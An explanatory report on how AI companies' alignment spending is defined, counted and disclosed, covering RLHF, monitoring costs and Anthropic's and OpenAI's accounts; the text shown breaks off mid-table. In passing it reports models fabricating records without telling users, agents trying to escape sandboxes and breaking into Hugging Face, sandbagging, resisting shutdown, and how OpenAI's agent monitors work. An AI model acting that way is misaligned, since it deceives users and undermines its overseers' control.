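# How much AI companies spend on alignment research, and what the figures measure

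## What alignment spending consists of and who pays for it

AI alignment research tries to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend and value, and tests whether they do. It was earlier called "value alignment", and it is one part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), do much of this work themselves. Governments, charities and investors pay for some of it elsewhere.

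Anthropic and OpenAI both call safety central to what they do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company has always put a "substantial fraction" of its efforts into studying the risks of AI, addressing them and telling the public about them. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI promises to keep investing "substantial resources" in better measurement. Neither statement includes an amount. No AI company publishes a total for alignment, so readers have only pledges, percentages and outsiders' guesses at staff numbers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of staffing to conclude that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A count of people leaves out the computers they use, which may well cost more than the staff do.

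### One failure, and the kinds of work around it

OpenAI uses AI systems it calls auditor agents to search for ways to make another model misbehave. Their findings, according to OpenAI, include models that fabricated replacement records and did not tell the user. Suppose the records were a clinic's appointments. The model has refilled the table, but the user wanted the real appointments or, if they were gone, to be told so. This gap between what the user meant and what the model did is a failure of alignment.

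Alignment research on this case would mean finding out what in the training led to the behaviour, changing the training so that the next model reports the loss, and building a test that shows whether it does. OpenAI says that when an audit exposes a gap, its researchers build such a test by turning the finding into a fixed set of scored tasks, then compare models on it.

Other kinds of work could also affect the same incident. Safeguards are systems around a model, such as filters and monitors, that block or detect harmful use or behaviour. A monitor might keep the false appointments out of the database, but the model would still tend to invent them. Security protects a company's models, code and computers against theft, intrusion and escape by its own agents. OpenAI's audits also found models that tried to cross the boundary of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to recover lost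 data, and maintaining that boundary is security work. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make models able to do more. A more capable model might have recovered the real appointments, and nobody would have seen the failure, but the model could still have had the same underlying tendency.

AI safety covers alignment, preventing misuse, and testing models for dangerous capabilities. Misuse differs from the clinic case because the model may be doing exactly what the user intends, such as helping with a cyberattack.

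OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* names model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring separately, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* has separate headings for securing research environments, monitoring and alignment research. Figures tend to combine these categories. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic reassigned technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, but the count of people covers all four, so the number who went to alignment can't be worked out from it. Anyone who produces a figure has to decide whether to count alignment research alone, to add safety testing and safeguards, or to add security and the later training of products as well.

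### What the money buys

Most obviously, alignment spending pays for researchers who design experiments and engineers who build the tools and run them. A company can hire these people or reassign existing staff. Mathur reports that the staff Anthropic reassigned came mainly from three teams: pre-training (the first long stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and inference (running the finished model). Moving them need not increase the wage bill, but it takes their time away from work on new capabilities. A budget that shows only new money would not include that lost time.

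Researchers also need compute, the processing capacity used to train, test and run models. The auditor agents, for example, alter a task, observe how the model responds, adapt and try again, and every attempt uses chip time. OpenAI says it gives the agents "considerable compute" for this.

Companies use outside grants to pay for research they do not do themselves. OpenAI announced a grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI says independent researchers can pursue conceptual approaches outside the companies, while research that needs the newest models and a lot of compute is easier to do inside them. If that is right, grants would look small beside internal budgets even at a company that valued both equally, because the research they fund costs less.

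Finally, alignment work can delay model development. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen security and alignment, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays". OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that pausing training and evaluation in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims more broadly that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

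None of these statements includes a cost for the delay, and a precise estimate would be hard to make. The company loses the income or the lead it would otherwise have had, so any estimate depends on a guess about a launch that never happened. The chips may also be used for other work during the delay. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the following week the company's allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell while its allocation to other classes of model rose. An estimate that treated all the freed chips as unused would overstate the cost of that pause.

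### Why training and inference are different costs

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A company runs a large number of chips for weeks or months and pays for them before any customer uses the model. The cost of that run doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Each answer costs a little, so the total cost grows with use, and with a paid product the revenue usually grows too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a collection of data on the industry's spending and earnings, covers the costs of both training and inference.

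Alignment work uses compute for both training and inference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, is training. An audit is technically inference because it runs a trained model repeatedly, but no customer pays for the answers, so a company would reasonably call it research. Whether a spending breakdown counts audits as inference therefore depends on whether its inference line covers every use of a trained model or only the service to customers.

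A monitor checks the output of other models while they work, so it costs money for as long as they run. Suppose a research study costs $10 million once, while a monitor costs $1 for every thousand answers it checks. The monitor would cost $1 million for a billion answers and $100 million for a hundred billion. If the product grew that much, the company could truthfully report a steep rise in safety spending, although its researchers may have learned nothing new about alignment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on the extra computation that new monitoring requires. The percentage describes computation added to other work, but a reader could mistake it for the share of compute that OpenAI gives to safety research.

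Where a company gets its compute for safety research also affects whether new capabilities are delayed. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the company takes extra compute for safety from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it takes the compute from capability research, new capabilities arrive later, and so do the better services that customers would have had from them. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure any company's actual spending, but it implies that an analyst who adds the cost of this delay to the cost of the chips moved out of capability research would count largely the same loss twice.

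### Who pays

Five kinds of payer supply the money:

- AI companies pay for their own researchers and compute, out of revenue and the capital they raise.
- Foundations tied to a company, such as the OpenAI Foundation, can make grants in their own name, though their wealth may depend on the company's shares.
- Philanthropic funders, with no model of their own to sell, support researchers at universities and non-profit organisations.
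- Governments pay for public institutes that test models, and for outside research through funds such as The Alignment Project.
- Venture investors buy shares in young laboratories, some of which set out to make AI safer and more capable at the same time.

Venture money is the hardest of these to classify. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, describes Safe Superintelligence Inc, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024. (Superintelligence means AI that surpasses human abilities across a broad range of tasks.) The company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and it plans to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. One person could count an investment in the company entirely as safety spending and another entirely as capabilities spending, and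 the company's description of itself would not settle which is right.

Money also passes from one payer to another. OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project is an expense for OpenAI and income for the fund, so a tally that includes both the company's giving and the fund's total counts the grant twice. Adding the capital a young laboratory raised to what it later spent also counts the same money twice.

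### Five questions to ask of a figure

Most of the trouble with spending figures comes out under five questions:

1. What does the figure count?
2. What total is it a share of?
3. Which period does it cover?
4. Has the company promised the money or compute, or already used it?
5. Who says so?

We can apply them to a claim from an invented company: "We devote 20% to safety." The company spends $10 billion a year: $5 billion on serving customers, $3 billion on compute for training and research, $1.5 billion on staff, and $500 million on everything else. Its claim could mean any of the following.

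| 20% of what | Amount |
|---|---|
| All costs, one year | $2 billion |
| Compute for training and research, one year | $600 million |
| Staff costs, one year | $300 million |
| Compute for training and research, one week | about $12 million |

The largest reading is more than 150 times the smallest, and the company could defend each of them as true.

The estimate also depends on what "safety" includes. If the $600 million reading is right and three quarters of the money goes on product filters, monitoring and protection against theft, that would leave $150 million for alignment research, or 5% of the compute for training and research. A reader who took "safety" to mean alignment would overestimate alignment spending by a factor of four, even though no one had lied.

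A figure can cover a shorter period than its headline suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports an estimate that covers only 13 to 20 July. A single week can be unusual. If a large training run starts or finishes that week, safety's share of compute falls or rises even though the safety researchers have changed nothing.

"Devote" can describe a plan, a standing policy or past spending, so the word alone doesn't show whether a company has promised money or compute (a pledge) or used it (an outlay). Even a pledge that the company keeps in full can shrink as a share of its total. If a company promised 20% of the compute it had on the day of the announcement, and its compute then doubled, the promised amount would be 10% of the new total.

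Spending figures usually come from the company itself, and outsiders have little to check them against. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's delay to pre-training, points out that the company's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the postponement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give its outside assessors access to models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff. That list does not include financial records, so the assessors may learn a good deal about how the models behave without learning what the company spent on them. Anthropic disclosed its delay in the prospectus for its share sale as well as in Amodei's essay, and the Tech Trenches commentary gives the prospectus more credence because a false statement there carries legal risk. The same would apply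 to a spending figure if a company included one in its prospectus.

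## Deciding which work counts as alignment

Adding up alignment spending requires a rule for which work to count. Three plausible rules are based on why the company funded the work, whether it would have paid for the same work just to sell its products, and whether the work lowered risk more than it raised capability. An experiment to find out whether a model hides its aims from its developers would usually count under all three, while buying extra chips to serve customers would count under none. Much of what companies spend under the name of safety is less clear-cut, and the rules often give different results for it.

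### Purpose, counterfactual and effect

Government statisticians have faced a similar problem with research and development (R&D) for more than half a century. They follow the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets many standards for economic statistics. The manual defines R&D as work done to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. The work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

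The OECD sorts R&D mainly by the expected use of the results. Basic research has no particular application in view. Applied research aims at a specific practical objective, and experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve products while producing some new knowledge. The same task can therefore be classified differently depending on its purpose. A routine blood test at a medical check is not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug is.

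A purpose test for alignment would work the same way. If a company runs a thousand test conversations as a standard check before a launch, that is product testing, but if it runs them to learn whether a new training method makes models more honest, that is alignment research. The manual doesn't mention alignment, so this is an adaptation, but two of its rules carry over well. The OECD recommends classifying projects rather than departments, because the same staff in the same unit often do several types of work. This rule is even more useful if, as Anthropic claims, safety is spread across its teams. The OECD also calls for records of each project's purpose and funder. Without them, a company could decide afterwards that a project had been about alignment.

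The weakness of the purpose test is that it relies mainly on the company's own account of its purposes, and the company may honestly have two at once.

The counterfactual test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the company says. It excludes any work that a company that cared only about sales would have paid for. The remaining work is the extra effort the company makes for the sake of safety, which is arguably what people want to know about when they ask how seriously it takes the problem. But the result depends on the customers as much as on the company. If customers stopped buying assistants that fabricate records, a sales-only company would pay for research into fabrication, so the test would no longer count that research, even though the same people were running the same experiments. Nobody can observe the sales-only company either, so every answer is partly a guess.

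The effect test comes closest to measuring what matters, but it is the hardest to apply because effects may take years to appear, risk and capability have no common unit, and scores on some safety benchmarks rise with general capability. Under this test, a year of serious but fruitless alignment research would also count as no alignment spending, even though the company had paid for it. The OECD, by contrast, counts a project as R&D even when its results are negative, because the researchers still did the work.

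### RLHF as a hard case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets a different verdict from each test. The standard early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages, and hired about 40 contractors to help teach it to follow instructions. They proceeded in three steps:

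1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same request. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The reward model scored new answers from the first model, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted that model towards higher scores.

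For the largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the supervised step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and the reinforcement learning step took 60. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the reinforcement learning used about 1.6% as much compute. These figures cover single training runs and exclude contractors' pay and experimental runs. Ouyang and colleagues say only that data collection and all the compute together came to "a fraction" of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-3.

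This ratio is too old to apply to current models. Reinforcement learning has since become a major stage of training, and much of it teaches models to do harder tasks. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, it also kept its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An analyst who counted all reinforcement learning as alignment would now include a lot of capabilities work.

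InstructGPT was a large improvement on GPT-3 at modest cost. Contractors preferred the tuned 175-billion-parameter model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time (±3 points). They also preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned one with 175 billion. These judges were paid contractors rating answers to requests that came mostly from customers, though the result is sometimes retold as "users preferred it". On tasks that called for answers based only on the supplied text, the tuned models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about 25% less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but they did not improve significantly on two standard tests of bias.

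InstructGPT passes the purpose test because Ouyang and colleagues describe it as part of a research programme to align AI systems with human intentions. In a footnote, they distinguish it from the fine-tuning that companies commonly do to make a model perform well for their own use. This distinction suggests that research into whether RLHF works, and where it fails, counts as alignment research, while using a settled version of the method to prepare the next product for launch is product work. The OECD similarly treats experimental development as over when the work is no longer novel or uncertain, though deciding exactly when that happens takes "engineering judgement".

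Whether RLHF counts as alignment work under the counterfactual test depends on the date. By 2022, a company interested only in sales would gladly have paid for it. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. Five years earlier, this was much less obvious, and such a company might well have turned the project down. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team there, recalls that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

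### Did RLHF do more harm than good?

Applying the effect test to RLHF raises a dispute that people in AI safety have had for years. Critics say RLHF made chatbots saleable, and that the money this attracted sped up the development of dangerous systems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends his decision to work on RLHF.

His main reason is that researchers need a working basic method before they can make progress on harder problems. With RLHF in place, they can see which failures remain, and several more ambitious proposals reuse its parts. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He thinks the commercial effect of RLHF was small, arguing that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also expects that holding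 it back would only have delayed progress and made it faster and more abrupt later.

In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He also guessed that RLHF was mostly responsible for ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because it was a conversational assistant that many people could easily use, at a time when few had noticed how good the underlying models were. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

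The disagreement depends on how much RLHF added over the next best method, which the evidence in the thread doesn't settle. Commenters compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which also had reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano considered the difference modest, but others said the two might have started from different training data. Another comment cited "Sydney", the Microsoft Bing chatbot, as proof that a chatbot without RLHF was "economically unviable", but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

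The two sides disagreed less about the money than it first seemed. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so his figure of $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and estimated that it might bring human-level general AI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. The critic thought this money sped up AI perhaps three to five times as much as the same amount of other AI investment. These are rough guesses, and Christiano was defending his own work, although he concedes in a later footnote that he was probably among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in those years.

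Even if they had agreed exactly on the acceleration, they would still have needed to weigh it against the benefit to safety research, which neither had quantified. The method's technical effects are also mixed. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a model that follows instructions better is also easier to misuse, and when they told their models to be as biased as possible, the tuned ones produced more toxic text than GPT-3. A post summarising a later critical review, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, describes the method as one that "offers new capabilities but faces many old problems".

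The counterfactual and effect tests can also conflict. Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for the harm from faster capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters in either case, and that the harm has to be weighed against the good. Anyone classifying budgets faces a similar problem, because the more certain it is that only a safety-minded company would have funded a piece of work, the more responsible that company is for the work's side effects on capabilities.

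Purpose is the best of the three tests for a spending figure, because a company can record it when it approves a project. The counterfactual test is a useful check on work that customers would have paid for, and the effect test is for judging later whether the money did any good. This approach counts research into RLHF as alignment research, but not its routine use. Christiano takes a similar position. He rejects the idea that improving or studying RLHF is automatically "alignment", and wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure.

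### Interpretability, filters, monitoring and security

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. *The Checklist* (2024), a personal view by the head of a safety research group at Anthropic, treats it as a potential source of unusually strong evidence that a model is safe. A project that looks for signs that a model is concealing something is alignment research, but the same tools can help engineers find out why a training run is going badly. ITPro reports that researchers from Goodfire, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, will analyse models during training for "debugging and alignment", and that their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. If nobody has split such a project's spending by purpose, it is better to give a low figure that excludes it and a high figure that includes it than to invent a percentage.

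A behaviour specification is a document that sets out how a model should behave. Alignment research includes deciding what the model should do when its instructions conflict and finding training methods that make it comply. Applying the finished document to every new product is routine post-training (the stages of training that turn a pre-trained model into a product). Some related work is neither alignment research nor routine post-training. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the risk of AI persuasion to the company's specification, the Model Spec, along with restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The restrictions and investigations protect against misuse by users, so they belong with safeguards.

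Dangerous-capability tests also mostly fall outside alignment research, because they measure what a model can do, and alignment is about what it is inclined to do. OpenAI tracks three areas under its framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches the level it calls High, and a perfectly obedient model could reach that level. There are some exceptions among the areas where OpenAI is still developing tests. These areas include sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and undermining safeguards. A test of whether a model chooses on its own to do either is a test of its alignment.

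Misuse filters are easier to classify. They are safeguards, as are monitors, which can also catch a model acting against its user. Building and stress-testing these systems is safeguards work too. *The Checklist* has separate goals for aligning a model through fine-tuning and for surrounding it with protections that would hold even if it were trying to cause serious harm. It suggests that, for now, work on those protections may matter as much for safety as more conventional alignment work. Leaving safeguards out of an alignment figure therefore doesn't imply that they are less valuable.

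Operating a safeguard can take a lot of compute, as the monitoring of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) shows. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's system uses small classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, that it produces. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which check the whole sequence of actions for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and estimates that the system's overhead is 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Hardly any of this added compute is used to learn something new. The exception is research into monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Studying why some training methods lead a model to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning is alignment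 research, even if the monitoring team pays for it.

A company that cared only about sales would still pay for a good deal of security to keep competitors from copying its work. *The Checklist* lists two kinds of protection separately. Protecting model weights is mainly meant to stop criminals or hostile states from stealing a dangerous model, while protecting research secrets helps the company stay at or near the front of the field. Since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, security has also meant keeping the company's own agents in. That kind has little commercial use beyond avoiding another scandal, but it is containment, which may not make a model any better disposed.

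### How much protection is not alignment

In a post on 18 November 2026, OpenAI divides its protections into four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Only the first is about what the model is inclined to do.

OpenAI says it needs the other three because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during research it relies heavily on security and sandboxing. It believes that frontier models should train with no live internet access, and it has rebuilt its research systems to match. Sandboxes restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut off the whole cluster. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out. Alignment becomes more important as a model moves towards release and gains more access.

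A rising safety budget is ambiguous if it includes containment. A company might spend more on containment because it has become more careful, or because its models have become more capable while its ability to align them has not kept up. In the second case, total safety spending would grow fastest when alignment research was making the least progress.

OpenAI's post uses the layers to explain the system and attaches no money to them, so alignment being one of four layers doesn't mean that it gets a quarter of the company's spending on protection. OpenAI's scheme from August, as Help Net Security reports it, had only three parts: monitoring, alignment and security. Alignment went from one item in three to one in four within three months, but the change of headings is no evidence that any researcher changed jobs. The August account gives an idea of how expensive the other layers can be. It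 describes substantial engineering work to meet the new security standards, with "significant costs and delays to frontier research".

### Three counts

Companies draw these lines in different places, so it helps to use three nested counts and state which one a figure is based on. The last column of the table applies them to the invented company from the section on what alignment spending consists of. That company spends $3 billion a year on compute for training and research, and calls $600 million of it "safety". As before, $150 million of the $600 million goes to alignment research. In this example, the rest divides into $300 million for capability tests, filters and monitoring, and $150 million for security. Another $400 million goes to routine post-training, which the company doesn't call safety.

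| Count | What it includes | Compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Alignment research: finding out why models depart from what people intend, developing ways to prevent it, and testing whether they work | $150 million (5%) |
| Middle | The narrow count, plus dangerous-capability tests and safeguards such as misuse filters and monitors | $450 million (15%) |
| Wide | The middle count, plus security and the routine post-training of products | $1 billion (33%) |

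The narrow count measures how much a company spends on alignment. The middle count is nearer to what most people mean by AI safety, but it grows with the number of customers because it includes the running costs of filters and monitors. It would be sensible to report those costs separately from the cost of developing the safeguards. The wide count is mostly useful as an upper limit, since it includes all post-training, which some people regard as alignment because it makes a model do what users ask. The company's own figure of $600 million matches none of the three, because it includes security and leaves out post-training. Real figures will often fail to match them too, and the best one can do is to say what each figure includes.

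### Is building frontier models itself safety spending?

There is an argument that would make even the wide count too small. It starts from the claim that safety research needs the most advanced models. *The Checklist* states a version of that claim: Anthropic's ability to do safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology", so staying close to the frontier is perhaps its top priority for the time being, subject to demanding safety constraints. The author doesn't go on to claim the cost of the models as a safety expense. Someone who wanted to do so would need three premises:

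1. Important safety research can be done only on the most capable models.
2. A company can count on having such models only if it builds them.
3. Whatever the research requires is part of the cost of the research.

The first premise is true of some research. Some failures may not appear until a model is capable enough to produce them, and Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen with systems much closer to posing a risk than those of 2023. But he also recommends building small artificial examples of the failures people fear. The InstructGPT experiments included a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3.

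The second argument, that researchers must build the models they want to study, is weaker than it was. METR, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro. None of the four had to build the models they will examine. But somebody has to build them, and the assessors need OpenAI's permission to study them. A company that wants to direct its own research for years has some reason not to depend on a competitor's permission.

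The argument fails at its third premise. Cancer researchers need a hospital with patients, but nobody reports the hospital's whole budget as cancer research, because the hospital would treat those patients anyway. A company that cared only about sales would also train its frontier model, so safety research adds only the cost of the additional resources the researchers use.

If training a model counted as safety spending because alignment researchers need the model, the invented company's entire $3 billion of compute for training and research would count. So would the $5 billion it spends on serving customers, because their payments fund the training, and the rest of its budget would be hard to exclude. A company with a single alignment researcher who needed its newest model could report that close to 100% of its budget went to safety.

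The figure could also move in the wrong direction. If the company cut its alignment research from $150 million to $75 million and spent $1 billion more on training runs, its "safety spending" on compute alone would rise from $3 billion to $3.925 billion. A reader could use this figure to judge the company's size, but not whether it is doing more or less about alignment.

None of this refutes the view that a careful company does more good at the frontier than away from it, but that view is a reason for the company to exist, not a rule for classifying its spending. The sensible rule is to count the compute that alignment researchers use, including the compute for any model they train in order to study it. If a company trained a frontier model purely for research and never sold access to it, the whole run could fairly count. If it trains one model to sell, and then a second copy on different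 data to see whether the change makes the model more honest, only the second run counts.

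## What company accounts and disclosure rules show

Once a company has decided what to count as alignment research, it still has to work out how much it spent, and it would naturally start with its accounts. Anthropic published no accounts until the autumn of 2026, when it prepared to sell shares to the public. To sell them, it had to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Most of that document is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances and risks to investors.

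Press figures come from different versions of it. Reporters saw a confidential draft in September. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October, an amendment of 2 November added third-quarter results, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November. The SEC declared the registration effective the next day, when Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share. The version can make a large difference. Anthropic's commitments to future spending, nearly all of it on compute, came to $518 billion in the draft and $895.4 billion in the November amendment. (These are promises to pay, so they don't belong in a tally of outlays.)

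### Anthropic's totals

Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. For the first half of 2026, The Indian Express reports revenue of $16.3 billion, compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion and an operating loss of $693 million. Revenue plus the loss gives operating expenses of about $17.0 billion.

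For the nine months to September, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $33.24 billion and a rise in compute expenses of $14.4 billion, or 329%. That implies total compute expenses of about $18.8 billion.

| Period | Revenue | Operating expenses | Compute and infrastructure | Compute's share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.65 billion | $7.33 billion | 58% |
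| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | about $17.0 billion | $8.95 billion | 53% |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | about $34.5 billion | about $18.8 billion | 54% |

Anthropic's expenses in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, more than in the first half of the year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports the return to an operating loss, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to compute bought at short notice. If Anthropic had kept its quarterly safety spending constant, safety's share of operating expenses would have fallen by about half. A percentage from the first half therefore can't be applied to the second.

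Anthropic's net loss is the wrong total to use because most of it was not money spent. The loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had raised money through instruments that can convert into shares, and as the company's value rose, so did the recorded value of what it owed the holders of those instruments.

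### What Anthropic discloses about safety

None of these amounts is for safety. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* says that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the September draft. Published coverage of the public filing, including a long review by the newsletter thezvi, doesn't report a figure either. This coverage is weaker evidence than a search of the full document, so anyone who needs to be certain would need to check the notes to the financial statements in the final prospectus.

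CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risk factors. These include models that resist being shut down, misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, and new models arriving too fast for the company to evaluate them. According to The Indian Express, the draft describes the returns on safety investment as unclear, and safety research as competing with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. This confirms that safety research takes resources the company could use elsewhere, but not how much.

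Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* quotes Anthropic's belief that building reliable and secure AI is a shared responsibility and "that the market will reward it". If the market does, a company that cared only about sales would pay for some of the same work, and the counterfactual test would exclude that work from alignment spending.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a commitment of $200 million to work with governments on studying AI's effects on the economy and society. Research on jobs and growth falls outside all three counts of safety spending, and the commitment is a pledge, which doesn't show how much has been spent.

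Anthropic's intended readers may explain some of the silence. In thezvi's view, the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and tries to sound like a normal business. That interpretation is plausible for a document meant to sell shares. Legal risk deters false statements in a prospectus, but it gives a company little reason to volunteer a figure that nobody requires. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes materiality, the test of what a company must disclose, as the company's own judgement of what a reasonable investor would find important. A hypothetical safety budget of $500 million would have been 4% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, and the company could argue that investors did not need to see it separately.

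### How far the accounts divide compute

Anthropic reports its expenses by function and does not list research compute and inference compute separately. Compute costs appear in all three main categories: cost of revenue (mostly inference for paying customers), research and development, and sales and marketing.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* roughly divides Anthropic's $8.95 billion in compute spending for the first half of 2026. Subtracting $2.38 billion for serving customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. This remainder isn't all training, because Anthropic's own use of Claude, such as when its engineers have Claude write code, is inference.

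The $5.93 billion is useful mainly as a rough ceiling on spending on compute for alignment research, since it should include most of that compute along with a great deal of other work. The accounts don't give enough detail for a narrower estimate. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and notes that the company doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

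Anthropic estimated in a blog post that safety took 6% of its compute for AI research and development in a sample week in July. Business Today calls this 6% of the company's computing power. Based on the first-half figures, the company's total compute would be about 50% larger than its research and development compute.

### OpenAI and Alphabet

OpenAI has published less. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said the sale won't happen this year. The journalist Ed Zitron made its 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors, which treats the numbers as reported rather than filed, gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

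The most detailed information available about those costs is who received the money. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute and one of its investors. A payment to Microsoft could have paid for compute to train a model, serve ChatGPT's customers or run an alignment experiment. The hypothetical $500 million safety budget would be 1.5% of OpenAI's costs but 4% of Anthropic's, so comparing the percentages would partly measure the size of the companies.

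Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $49.3 billion of research and development spending in its audited accounts for 2024. That figure covers engineering for Search, YouTube, Android, cloud services and self-driving cars as well as the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Alphabet separates out some shared AI research, including the development of its general AI models, but reports it in a residual category with corporate overheads. If Alphabet spent $150 million on alignment research, that would be 0.3% of its research and development spending, whereas the same sum was 5% of research compute at the invented company described earlier. Readers could infer almost nothing from the low percentage about how Google DeepMind treats alignment.

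### Why accounting rules produce no safety line

US companies follow standards set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose authority the SEC recognises. Its rule on research and development, Topic 730, defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that might lead to a new product, service or process, or greatly improve an existing one. Companies must generally record the cost as an expense when they incur it, and they must disclose the total for each period. They don't have to divide that total by subject, so an AI company can publish one research figure without saying how much of it went on alignment, just as a drug company can without saying how much went on cancer.

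Safety work would not all be in that total anyway. The accounts follow what a cost did for the business, so work that serves one safety purpose can end up on several lines. No company has published such a mapping for safety, but it would probably look something like this:

| Work | Likely line in the accounts |
|---|---|
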